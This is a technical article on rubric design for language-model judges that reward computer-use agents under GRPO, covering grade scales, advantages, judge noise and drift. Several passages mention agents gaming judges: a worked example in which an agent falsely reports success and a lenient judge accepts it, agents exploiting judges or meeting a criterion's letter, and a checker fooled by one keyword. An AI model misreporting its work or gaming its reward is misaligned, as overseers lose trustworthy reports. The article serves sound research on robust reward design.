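# Rubric design for language-model judges of multi-step agent behaviour

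## How a judge's grades become a training reward

A computer-use agent is a language model that carries out tasks in software. It receives a screenshot or tool output, chooses an action such as a click or a command, and repeats this with each result until it stops or runs out of steps. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task several times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes the behaviour in high-reward attempts more likely. Increasingly, a second language model, called the judge, supplies the reward. It reads the trajectory, which is the full record of an attempt's reasoning, actions, screens and tool outputs, and grades it according to written instructions called the rubric.

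A rubric writer can have the judge grade dimensions, which are named qualities that apply across tasks, such as completion or avoidance of side effects, or criteria, which are specific to one task, such as "the output file is a PDF". The writer also picks an ordinal scale, which is a set of ordered grades such as 1 to 5, and may write anchors, which describe what earns each grade. A formula then combines the grades into one reward. Much of the cleanest evidence about these choices comes from judges that grade text, not agents, so it matters what each study graded.

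### Why a model does the grading

When a task leaves a checkable trace, a program can supply the reward by opening the exported file or querying the database and returning 1 or 0. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) value such checks because other people can audit and reproduce them. But somebody has to write one for each task, and *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists ways they fail. A rule cannot enumerate every valid answer to an open request, with drawing a picture as the paper's extreme case. It reads an application's internal state through a parser that stops working when the application changes version. Stored answers also become outdated, for example when a question asks for a company's chief executive and the company appoints a new one. On about 1,000 trajectories, a judge built on the coding agent Codex disagreed with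 the rules 71 times, and people who rechecked those cases blind agreed with the judge more often than with the rules.

Programs also miss whatever their writers did not think to measure. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which builds training tasks for computer-use agents, gives the example of a chart with the right values but no axis labels. A program that inspects the data passes the chart, but a judge that sees the final screen can catch the missing labels. The program's advantage is that its scores vary little from one check to the next.

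People could do the grading, but slowly. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for testing judges. Labelling 1,019 trajectories for it took roughly 800 hours of human work, with three annotators on each trajectory and a review of the disputed ones. Evaluation and training together can require millions of verdicts.

Long agent runs are hard for a model judge to grade. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failure may show only briefly, in a single screenshot, and that a success may come by an unexpected path. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats every checker as a stand-in for what the user wanted. According to the paper, tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to game, but they cover little of the user's intent. Expert review covers it well but does not scale.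 Model judges scale and cover more of the intent than tests do, but an agent that keeps improving can learn to exploit them.

### From trajectory to advantage

Suppose an agent attempts the task "export the March invoices as a PDF and email them to the accountant" four times. In attempt A, the accountant receives the right PDF after one small detour. In attempt B, the accountant also receives the PDF, but the agent takes a longer route and the file contains a stray page. In attempt C, the agent produces a nearly correct PDF but leaves the email in the drafts folder. In attempt D, the agent exports February's invoices, never opens the mail program and reports success. A judge grades each trajectory from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. A 5 on side effects means that the agent disturbed nothing it should have left alone.

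| Attempt | Completion | Correctness | Side effects | Efficiency | Mean | Rescaled to 0–1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 | 0.94 | +1.18 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.25 | 0.81 | +0.51 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3.75 | 0.69 | −0.17 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2.75 | 0.44 | −1.52 |

The reward in the invoice example is the mean of the four grades. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the general form as a weighted sum, $r = \sum_k w_k s_k$, where $s_k$ is the score for rubric item $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. In the example, every weight is a quarter. Subtracting 1 from the mean and dividing by 4 then rescales it to the range from 0 to 1.

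Training does not use the reward directly. It first computes an advantage, the number that determines how strongly an update reinforces or discourages an attempt. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate what reward to expect and measures each attempt against that estimate. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, drops the second model and compares attempts at the same task with one another. With $G$ attempts and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

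$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies this formula, called group standardisation, to whole agent trajectories and describes GRPO as fast becoming the standard for training agents. For the invoices, the group mean is 3.875 and the standard deviation is 0.74, so attempt A gets an advantage of (4.75 − 3.875) / 0.74, or +1.18. (The standard deviation here divides by four; dividing by three, the other common convention, would shrink every advantage by about 13%.) The rescaled rewards give the same four advantages, because standardisation removes any shift or stretch that all the attempts share.

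The advantage then enters the objective that the update maximises. Each token $t$ of attempt $i$ (tokens are the word fragments that the model produces) contributes

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

and the objective averages these contributions over the tokens of each attempt, then over the attempts in the group. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the updated agent divided by its probability under the agent that made the attempt. For A, with a positive advantage, raising the ratio raises the objective, but only up to $1+\varepsilon$, where the clipping removes any further gain. For D the objective rises as the ratio falls, down to $1-\varepsilon$. The last term penalises the agent for moving far from a reference model.

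An attempt's advantage therefore depends on the other attempts in its group. If the group had held only C and D, C would have received +1 for the same grades. With A and B also in the group, it gets −0.17, and training discourages it slightly. That number covers the whole attempt, so the steps in which C exported the file properly get −0.17 along with the step that left the email unsent. Every attempt earned a 5 for side effects, so that grade cancels out and has no influence on this group, however important the rubric's author considers it.

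Real pipelines follow this path with some variations. In SeekJudge, the judge grades seven dimensions from 0 to 100, including completion progress, path redundancy and the reliability of the evidence for success. A small regression model, rather than an average, converts the seven grades into one trajectory score. Wan and colleagues add twice the mean of the separate step scores, and GRPO standardises the total. The arithmetic in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) is closer to the invoice example, although its judge grades a model that predicts what a computer environment will return, rather than an agent. The judge gives each prediction 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the reward is five times the mean, so it ranges from 5 to 25. Where a program check exists, it is combined with this reward at a ratio of one to nine. If the judge returns no valid grade, the reward is 0, so a formatting error by the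 judge leaves the trained model with a lower reward than a completely wrong prediction would.

### Outcome reward and process reward

An outcome reward depends on whether the agent completed the task, while a process reward depends on how well it worked, regardless of the result. Rosset and colleagues compute both for web tasks. Their process reward is the number of rubric points earned divided by the number available, counting only the criteria that applied. Their outcome reward is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but can't log in because it has no password gets full process reward and no outcome reward. An agent that buys the product along with a warranty the user didn't ask for usually fails on outcome but loses only part of the process reward.

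The mean in the invoice example combines outcome and process. Completion and correctness mostly describe the outcome, efficiency describes the process, and side effects bear on both. A pure outcome reward would pass A and B and fail C and D, giving advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so it would not distinguish A from B. A rubric can keep both kinds of grade separate. For example, the annotators for Sun and colleagues graded efficiency (0, 0.5 or 1) only on trajectories that had succeeded.

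Papers use the word "process" differently. In *DeepSeekMath*, "process supervision" means a separate reward at the end of each reasoning step, whereas Rosset and colleagues give one process score to the whole trajectory.

### Random variance and consistent bias

Judge variance is the spread of grades for the same trajectory across repeated runs, prompts or judge models. Suppose a second run of the judge gives trajectory C a 4 on completion instead of a 3. C's mean rises to 4.00 and its advantage moves from −0.17 to +0.08, so training mildly encourages C instead of discouraging it. If such errors are random, they partly cancel over many groups.

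A judge's bias does damage when it depends on what an attempt looks like. A uniform bias, such as half a point added to every attempt, is harmless here because it disappears when the group mean is subtracted. Suppose the judge accepts D's closing claim of success and gives it 5 on completion. D's mean rises to 3.75, level with C, and its advantage improves from −1.52 to −0.90. C's advantage falls from −0.17 to −0.90, although its grades have not changed. Running the judge ten more times would not correct this if it accepts the claim each time. Passing failed attempts more often than failing successful ones is called leniency bias, and Sun and colleagues found it to be the shared failing of the judges in a test of 27 models on computer-use trajectories.

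Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, draw the line formally for pass-or-fail rewards. An error is random if, once the true result is fixed, it does not depend on the task or the output; it is systematic if it does. For random errors Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, give the expected verdict as

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = f^+ + (1 - f^+ - f^-)\,r^*$$

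where $r^*$ is the true result, $\tilde r$ the judge's verdict, $f^+$ the rate at which the judge passes failures and $f^-$ the rate at which it fails successes. Subtracting the group mean removes the lone $f^+$ and leaves the true signal, shrunk by the factor in brackets. (Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor.) A judge that at random passes 20% of failures and fails 10% of successes keeps 70% of the signal. No such formula covers systematic errors, because the agent can learn to trigger them. When Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a checker of arithmetic answers, moderate random errors mainly delayed learning, whereas a checker that passed any answer containing the word "python" drove performance close to zero.

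Repeating a grade reduces only the random part of a judge's error. Rosset and colleagues suggest running the later stages of their judge several times in parallel, then taking the median process score and the majority verdict on the outcome. A panel of different judges should dilute the biases of any one judge, but less than the panel's size suggests. Gupta and Joshi report that nine frontier judges carried about as much information as two independent votes.

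### Three meanings of judge drift

The term "judge drift" covers problems with quite different remedies. In one, the judge applies different standards to different trajectories. Rosset and colleagues saw this when a single model call both wrote the rubric and did the scoring, because the call tailored the criteria to whatever the agent had done. In the invoice example, the judge might mark B down for stray pages but never look for them in C. Rosset and colleagues therefore write the rubric from the task alone, before any model sees the trajectory. This drift does immediate harm under GRPO, which calculates each trajectory's advantage by comparing it with others in its group.

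A criterion's meaning can also change during training, even when its wording stays the same, because the agent changes. Shan and Shao call this semantic drift. "Accurate" separates attempts differently when most are right than when most are wrong, and an agent may learn to satisfy the letter of a criterion but not its purpose. They present the idea as a synthesis of the literature, not an established finding. They propose measuring drift as one minus the correlation between a criterion's current and original scores on a frozen set of responses. This seems to miss much of the problem, because with the judge frozen too, those scores can change only by chance, however much the agent has changed. Gupta and Joshi's result for an answer checker that worked without reference solutions is firmer evidence. As the model producing the answers grew stronger, the share of wrong answers that the checker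 rejected fell from 68% to 17%.

Finally, someone may replace the judge model or edit the rubric, perhaps without telling the people who depend on the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) detects such changes by having the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of text responses with human labels. Because the responses never change, a lasting shift in their scores can come only from the judge. The method detected an unannounced change of model version in all 60 runs. If a replacement between GRPO updates shifts all grades equally, the shift cancels within each group, but it would still distort a chart of average reward over time.

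*CogEvol* (2026) uses "drifts upward" in a different sense from these, to describe a consistent bias in a judge of educational web pages. Without anchors, the judge's grades clustered near the top of the scale.

### Measures of agreement

The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the spread in grades that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the graders or noise. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared people and models as graders of text. They prefer the intraclass correlation to the ordinary Pearson correlation, which stays perfect even if a judge always grades one point higher than people do.

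Cohen's kappa compares the rate at which two graders agree, $p_o$, with the rate expected by chance, $p_e$, given how often each grader uses each grade: $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$. In *LiteGUI* (2026), a judge of a screen agent's planning matched human grades 90.0% of the time but had a kappa of 0.79, which implies that the judge and the humans would have agreed on about 52% of the items by chance.

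Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. It works with any number of graders, even when some grades are missing, and on an ordinal scale it can treat grades of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than grades of 4 and 5.

A judge's false positive rate is the share of attempts that actually failed but that it passes, and its false negative rate is the share of successful attempts that it fails. Under leniency bias, the false positive rate is the higher of the two. Gupta and Joshi report that on one set of mathematics problems, a language-model judge had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, while a rule-based checker had no false positives and a false negative rate of 10.4%.

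## Mathematical analysis of the number of grade levels

If the judge in the invoice example reported only pass or fail, with a mean grade of 4 as the pass mark, A and B would score the same, as they do under a pure outcome reward. Training would also discourage C, which only left an email in the drafts folder, as strongly as D, which exported the wrong month and reported success. With a pass mark of 2.5, all four attempts would pass, so every reward would equal the group mean and the agent would learn nothing from the group.

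### Ties and groups without a signal

How often a whole group ties depends on the agent's success rate $p$ and the group size $G$. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026), a paper on multimodal reasoning, gives the probability that a pass-or-fail group contains only passes or only failures:

$$P_{\text{tie}} = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The chance that all eight verdicts in a group are identical is under 1% when the agent succeeds half the time, 43% when it succeeds one time in ten (or nine in ten), and 85% when it succeeds one time in fifty. Below a success rate of about 8%, most groups of eight carry no signal. Raising the reward for a pass doesn't help. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the expected variance of the rewards within a group as $c^2p(1-p)(G-1)/G$, where $c$ is the reward for a pass, $p$ is the success rate and $G$ is the group size. A larger $c$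 increases the variance in groups with mixed verdicts, but the variance stays zero in groups where all verdicts are identical.

Calculating $P_{\text{tie}}$ from an average success rate underestimates how often groups tie, because $P_{\text{tie}}$ is a convex function of $p$. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts at half of its tasks and 10% of its attempts at the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, which would imply that 0.8% of groups tie, but 43% actually do. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) states this as a general bound and reports that 69% of groups in one training run gave no signal.

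With more than two grades, the probability of a tie becomes the sum of $p_k^G$ over the grades, where $p_k$ is the share of attempts that get grade $k$. For the agent that passes one time in ten, ties fall from 43% to 0.3% if the judge splits the failures evenly between "partially met" and "not met". If the judge uses the middle grade for only 3% of attempts, however, ties fall only to 33%. How much an extra grade helps therefore depends on how often the judge uses it. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), which trains models to write reasoning for another system to execute, includes a lemma for the limiting case, in which a judge score is constant within a group and so adds no ranking information. Similarly, if nearly every attempt gets an 8 on a ten-point scale, the scale gives GRPO almost no ranking information. In practice, finer scales seem to break some ties. When *From Judgment Quality to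 Downstream Utility* (2026) compared ratings from 0 to 10 with true-or-false verdicts on text answers, the ratings left fewer ties in all eight settings.

Pass-or-fail rewards never reinforce a failed attempt, because its reward of 0 can't exceed the group mean. Graded rewards can reinforce one, as when C got an advantage of +1 in a group that held only C and D. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, regard this as a defect wherever correctness is objective. They subtract from each grade either the group mean or the lowest grade that counts as correct, whichever is larger. If that lowest grade is 4, C and D get −0.25 and −1.25 (before any division by the standard deviation), so training discourages both, but D much more. When the group mean rises above the threshold, the rule becomes ordinary GRPO and good attempts are compared with one another. The method needs a grade that separates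 right from wrong, and Garg and colleagues admit that how to choose it is an open question when the judge is poorly calibrated.

### The stretch ambiguity and the third grade

Pass-or-fail verdicts can also conceal changes in an agent's behaviour over the course of training, however many verdicts one collects. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, models each verdict as a hidden score on a continuous scale, compared with one cutoff. Take the four invoice means as hidden scores and 4 as the cutoff, and halve every score's distance from it. The scores 4.75, 4.25, 3.75 and 2.75 become 4.375, 4.125, 3.875 and 3.375. The good attempts have got worse and the bad ones better, yet every verdict is the same as before. In general, for a cutoff $\tau$ and any positive $d$, the stretch

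$$s' = \tau + d\,(s-\tau)$$

moves scores towards the cutoff or away from it but never across. Put a second cutoff at 3, so that the judge can answer "not met", "partially met" or "fully met", and the change shows: D moves from the lowest grade to the middle one.

The general argument needs an assumption about how the hidden scores are distributed. Say they follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The share of failures is then $\Phi((\tau-\mu)/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. From that share one can recover the fraction $(\tau-\mu)/\sigma$, but not $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately. A mean of 4.25 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a 60% pass rate at the cutoff of 4, and so does a mean of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 2. A cutoff at 3 tells them apart, because the lowest grade goes to 11% of attempts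 in the first case and 23% in the second. Two cutoffs $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ supply two known fractions, $a_1=(\tau_1-\mu)/\sigma$ and $a_2=(\tau_2-\mu)/\sigma$, and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{a_2-a_1}$$

after which $\mu$ follows. No stretch is left over.

Cole proves this for any number of criteria whose hidden scores are jointly Gaussian. Adding pass-or-fail criteria does not remove the ambiguity, because each one brings its own. A table of how often two verdicts agree can be used to infer how strongly their hidden scores correlate, but stretching a hidden score leaves its correlations unchanged. A third grade removes the ambiguity only for the criterion that has it, and a fourth or fifth removes no more of it.

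To test the idea, Cole trained a small language model with GRPO on mathematics problems (MATH), college science problems (SciBench) and health conversations (HealthBench). A fixed judge graded the text answers on seven criteria, or four for HealthBench. Cole fitted the Gaussian model to 8,192 early answers in each of MATH and SciBench, then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. In all 14 cases, the distribution of pass-or-fail verdicts did not change, as the algebra guarantees. With three grades instead of two, the distributions before and after differed by 0.02 to 0.11 in total variation, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. A tester who knew both distributions exactly could use 1,024 answers to detect even the least visible stretch at least 96.5% of the time. This is an upper limit for a real monitor, which would have to estimate the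 distributions.

Cole also assumes that ordinary improvement moves all criteria together, through one shared quality. In real training on MATH, this assumption predicted the later shares of each grade with an error of 0.119, compared with 0.322 for assuming no change. On HealthBench it did worse than assuming no change, with an error of 0.142 compared with 0.106. Cole suggests that different criteria may move separately on varied clinical tasks. The proof about the third grade doesn't depend on the shared-quality assumption, but the stretch tests didn't include HealthBench.

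A more direct threat to the proof is that the cutoffs may move. If the judge becomes stricter about "fully met" and more lenient about "partially met", the gap between the cutoffs widens, and the grades look as they would if the scores had moved closer together. In Cole's runs on MATH, the cutoffs drifted by 0.236 after allowing for shared improvement, while sampling noise would explain about 0.029. The proof also assumes that the hidden scores are normally distributed. Without that assumption, each extra cutoff fixes the scale at one more point, but scores can still move freely between cutoffs. So there is a case for more than three grades if the hidden scores are far from normal, but it can't be derived from the Gaussian model.

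Even on a continuous scale, the grades look the same whether an agent has improved or has merely adopted a manner that raises each criterion's grade in proportion to that criterion's sensitivity to shared quality. Cole constructed two cases with identical tables of grades whose predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points, although four searches through ordinary training outputs found no natural example. Detecting this kind of change requires outside evidence, such as reference answers or a different judge.

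Cole recommends that the judge say whether each criterion is fully, partially or not met, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Three grades are a minimum. More grades would do no harm in principle, but each adds a cutoff that must stay fixed and needs enough answers on both sides of it. Even with three grades, the middle one fell to 7% of answers on one criterion.

The result matters more for monitoring than for the advantages. If the judge reported the squeezed invoice scores in full, they would give the same four advantages as the originals, because group standardisation cancels a stretch that applies to all the scores. Stretching each criterion by a different amount would change the criteria's relative weights, and so could change the ranking. Cole does not prove anything about whether an agent trained on three grades ends up better than one trained on two.

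### How judge noise reverses an advantage

A finer grading scale lets more of the judge's signal into the reward, but also more of its noise. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive when that noise is enough to make the reward discourage behaviour it should encourage. Their judges graded travel plans for several people with conflicting wishes, but the derivation applies to any graded reward.

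Let the reward for attempt $j$ be its true value plus an error $\xi_j$, and let the errors be independent and normal with variance $\sigma_\xi^2$. GRPO works with the gap between an attempt and its group mean, so the gap that it sees is

$$\hat\Delta_j = \Delta_j + (\xi_j - \bar\xi)$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the true gap and $\bar\xi$ the average error. Each attempt's own error makes up a $G$-th part of that average, and this part cancels, which leaves noise with variance $\sigma_\xi^2(1-1/G)$. The advantage has the right sign unless the noise outweighs the true gap in the opposite direction, so

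$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\Delta_j|}{\sigma_\xi\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

The table applies this to the invoices. If the errors on the four dimensions are independent, a noise of 0.5 in the mean corresponds to a standard deviation of one grade on each dimension.

| Attempt | True gap from group mean | Correct sign, noise 0.25 | Correct sign, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.875 | over 99% | 98% |
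| B | +0.375 | 96% | 81% |
| C | −0.125 | 72% | 61% |
| D | −1.125 | over 99% | over 99% |

Noise is most likely to flip the sign of an attempt's advantage when its score is near the group mean. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) found the same in a simulation of eight partial solutions, where the noise came from estimating each one's chance of success by sampling. When the solutions differed only slightly, the probability of getting all eight signs right was below 50%, even with 512 samples per solution.

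To summarise a whole group, Zheng and colleagues divide the variance of the true gaps by the variance of the noise. For an attempt one standard deviation from the mean of a group of eight, the chance of a correct sign is 78% when this ratio is 0.5, 86% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 4. They also estimated the noise by rewording and rearranging plans for eight travellers without changing the content. The judges' scores for medium and good plans, on a scale from 1 to 10, had a variance of 1.10. With that much noise, the formula implies that a plan would have to lie about 1.3 points from its group's mean to have a 90% chance of the correct sign.

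A pass mark leaves this noise in the scores but changes which errors matter. If the judge gives C a 4 instead of a 3 on completion, C's advantage rises by only 0.25 under the finer grades. With a pass mark of 4, the same error makes C a pass and moves its advantage from −1 to +0.58. An error that lowers A's mean from 4.75 to 4.5 has no effect under the pass mark. Coarse grades hide errors far from a cutoff and magnify those close to it, so they suit tasks where attempts either clearly succeed or clearly fail.

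For pass-or-fail verdicts, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, add the division by the standard deviation that Gupta and Joshi's formula leaves out. The expected advantage of a good attempt exceeds that of a bad one by $J/\sigma$, where $J$ is the bracketed factor in that formula (the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate) and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. If half the attempts are truly successful, the judge in the earlier example, with a $J$ of 0.7, preserves 70% of the gap a perfect judge would give. If only a tenth are, it preserves 47%, because its false passes increase the standard deviation. In this model, noise slows learning without changing the final result as long as $J$ is positive, but training makes the agent worse when $J$ is negative. Experiments on Python programming with artificial errors reproduced the reversal.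 Like Gupta and Joshi's formula, the model covers only random errors.

Zheng and colleagues call their formula a best case. Real judges have systematic biases, most attempts lie closer to the mean than one standard deviation, and errors within a group correlate. Correlation can help, because any part of the error that the whole group shares cancels, as a uniform bias does, and the signs become more reliable than the formula predicts. A shared error does harm when it reverses the ranking instead of shifting all the scores equally. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses the case in which one error inverts all of a group's verdicts with probability $p$. On average the advantages are multiplied by $1-2p$, so inverting a tenth of groups leaves 80% of the signal, but every attempt in an inverted group gets the negative of its correct advantage.

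### More criteria instead of more levels

A rubric can also gain resolution by having more criteria. Eighteen pass-or-fail criteria with equal points give nineteen possible totals. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, argue for such partial credit because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. They want an answer that meets 17 of 18 criteria to earn nearly full reward, and they drop questions with fewer than four criteria because these tend to produce trivial rewards.

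A total still discards which criteria an attempt met. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace it with a method from educational testing, where examiners have long known that two pupils with the same number of right answers may differ in ability. Each attempt has an unknown quality $z$. Each criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality:

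$$P(\text{pass } j \mid z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

The likelihood of a pattern of verdicts is the product of these probabilities for the criteria the attempt passed and one minus the probability for each criterion it failed. Yazdani and colleagues multiply this likelihood by a normal prior for $z$ and use the value of $z$ that maximizes the product as the reward. They use a small network to predict each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text, and update the network with new verdicts as the agent changes.

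As an example, suppose two criteria have equal points and a discrimination of 1. An attempt of average quality meets "the file covers March" half the time ($b=0$) and "the file has no stray pages" 2% of the time ($b=2$). If one attempt meets only the first criterion and another meets only the second, they earn the same points. With a standard normal prior, the likelihood method gives the first attempt 0.43 and the second 0.62, because meeting a harder criterion is stronger evidence of quality. Meeting an additional criterion always raises the reward.

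The method's main assumption is that all the criteria measure one shared quality. With the same numbers, this leads it to score a tidy file for the wrong month above an untidy file for the right one, though no user would prefer the tidy file. A criterion's points reflect how much it matters, whereas its difficulty and discrimination reflect how much its verdict reveals about the shared quality, and a criterion can be both vital and easy to meet. Agent rubrics that combine completion with side effects seem especially likely to break the assumption, because an agent can finish a task faster by being careless with other files. Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several qualities for rubrics with explicit trade-offs.

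Where the assumption holds, we can calculate how well extra criteria substitute for extra levels. Fisher information measures how precisely data can estimate an unknown quantity. For one pass-or-fail criterion, it peaks at $(2/\pi)a_j^2$, when the attempt has an even chance of passing. A continuous measurement of the hidden score behind the verdict would provide $a_j^2$, so a well-placed pass-or-fail verdict keeps 64% of the information. Three well-placed grades keep 81%, and five keep 92%. Information adds up across independent criteria, so two well-placed pass-or-fail criteria provide more information than one continuous grade of equal discrimination. A criterion that an attempt has only a 2% chance of passing keeps 12%. These percentages apply to small differences in quality near the cutoffs. When attempts differ widely compared with the judge's noise, some lie far from any cutoff, and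 finer scales help more.

Yazdani and colleagues also prove that no single-number summary of the verdicts has a higher signal-to-noise ratio for small differences in quality than the likelihood score, which is the slope of the log-likelihood at a given quality. When criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, fixed points for each criterion can't match it at every quality level. The guarantee doesn't carry over exactly to the reward they train on, which also depends on the prior and on how sharply the likelihood peaks. The advantage over weighted totals also depends on the shape of the curve. With the logistic curve that many such models use, the ranking depends only on the sum of the discriminations of the criteria passed, so attempts that pass the same number of criteria stay tied when all discriminations are equal.

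Using the normal curve with equal discriminations separated 83% of the pairs with equal pass counts on medical text answers and 39% on science text answers. The full method reduced the share of tied pairs in groups of eight from 5.8% to 3.6% on the medical answers, but only from 20.6% to 19.1% on the science answers. Answers with identical verdicts on every criterion tie under any formula, and 52% to 81% of criteria had the same verdict for every answer in a group.

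The likelihood also treats verdicts as independent once quality is known. Two criteria that test nearly the same thing violate this assumption, so the method counts the same evidence twice. Yazdani and colleagues found that shared quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria, and most of the rest was between criteria with similar wording. When they corrupted a fifth of the judge's verdicts on particular criteria, the likelihood reward stayed closer to the clean advantages than the plain share of criteria passed did. The plain share did slightly better when the errors fell evenly on all criteria, or when the judge was lenient in a way that depended on an answer's length.

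## Mathematical analysis of rescaling and weighting scores

Rescaling the invoice grades to the range from 0 to 1 left all four advantages unchanged. The range matters when the pipeline does more than standardise the reward, for example by adding a bonus or applying a pass mark.

### Why a shared linear formula cancels

Suppose the attempts in a group have total grades $s_1,\dots,s_G$ with mean $\bar s$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a developer maps each of them by $r_i = a s_i + b$ with $a>0$. The mean reward is then $a\bar s + b$, so each reward lies $a(s_i-\bar s)$ from the mean. The standard deviation is the root of the average squared distance, which makes it $a\sigma$. The advantage is therefore

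$$\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)}=\frac{a(s_i-\bar s)}{a\sigma}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma}$$

and both $a$ and $b$ have gone. A negative $a$ would reverse every sign, so the formula must be increasing. It must also be the same for every attempt in the group, although different groups may use different formulas.

The invoice example confirms this for two common choices:

| Attempt | Mean grade $s$ | $(s-1)/4$ | $s/5$ | Advantage under all three |
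|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 | +1.18 |
| B | 4.25 | 0.81 | 0.85 | +0.51 |
| C | 3.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | −0.17 |
| D | 2.75 | 0.44 | 0.55 | −1.52 |
| Group mean | 3.875 | 0.719 | 0.775 | |
| Standard deviation | 0.740 | 0.185 | 0.148 | |

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove the same invariance in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. They note that the cancellation is exact only without the small constant $\varepsilon$ that most implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With their $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001, the invoice advantages change by less than 0.1%.

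The two formulas convert the worst grade differently. Min-max rescaling, $(s-1)/4$, turns a 1 into 0, whereas dividing by the maximum turns it into 0.2. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) divide by the maximum in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their judge graded complete agent trajectories from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, such as state tracking and error recovery, and they divided the averages by five to draw a chart, where an agent with the worst grade on every trajectory would appear at 0.2. The formulas also produce different ratios. An average of 4 becomes twice an average of 2 when both are divided by five (0.8 against 0.4), but three times as large under min-max rescaling (0.75 against 0.25). Neither ratio means much, because the scale is ordinal. Bai and colleagues used these scores only for the chart, not as a reward.

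The two formulas are identical on a scale that starts at 0. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) train an agent that searches the web and writes research reports. Their judge grades each report from 0 to 2 on each criterion, and they divide the grade by two. They leave other scales to future work.

### Where the range matters

Some versions of GRPO subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. This cancels the shift $b$ but not the stretch $a$. A's advantage is +0.22 under $(s-1)/4$ and +0.18 under $s/5$, and the other advantages shrink in the same proportion. As Li and colleagues note, the optimiser Adam, which adjusts its own step sizes, compensates for a change of scale that affects every advantage equally. But the change still alters the balance between the advantages and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If tasks in one batch use different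 ranges, those with wider ranges have more influence on the update.

When a developer adds the judge's score to an outcome reward, the score's range affects how much it counts relative to that reward. Suppose a program gives A and B a reward of 1 because the accountant received the PDF, and gives C and D 0. If the developer adds the raw mean grade, C's advantage is −0.52 and D's is −1.36. If the developer adds $(s-1)/4$ instead, the program's reward dominates the sum, and the advantages become −0.80 and −1.18. The update then distinguishes much less between leaving an email in the drafts folder and exporting the wrong month.

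*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains tool-using agents for safety and scores each trajectory on four weighted dimensions: tool-use safety, argument safety (what the agent passes to its tools), response safety and helpfulness. If $p$ is the weighted share of criteria that a trajectory meets, the rubric reward is $2p-1$, which ranges from −1 to 1. A trajectory that runs out of tokens gets a fixed reward of −0.5, and a finished trajectory with no reasoning in its final response loses 0.6.

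Without the extra penalties for strict criteria, a finished attempt scores below an unfinished one if it meets criteria worth less than a quarter of the total weight. If Loye and colleagues had kept the range from 0 to 1, any finished attempt with reasoning would have scored higher than an unfinished one. The deduction for missing reasoning would also have been equivalent to failing 60% of the criteria by weight, instead of 30%.

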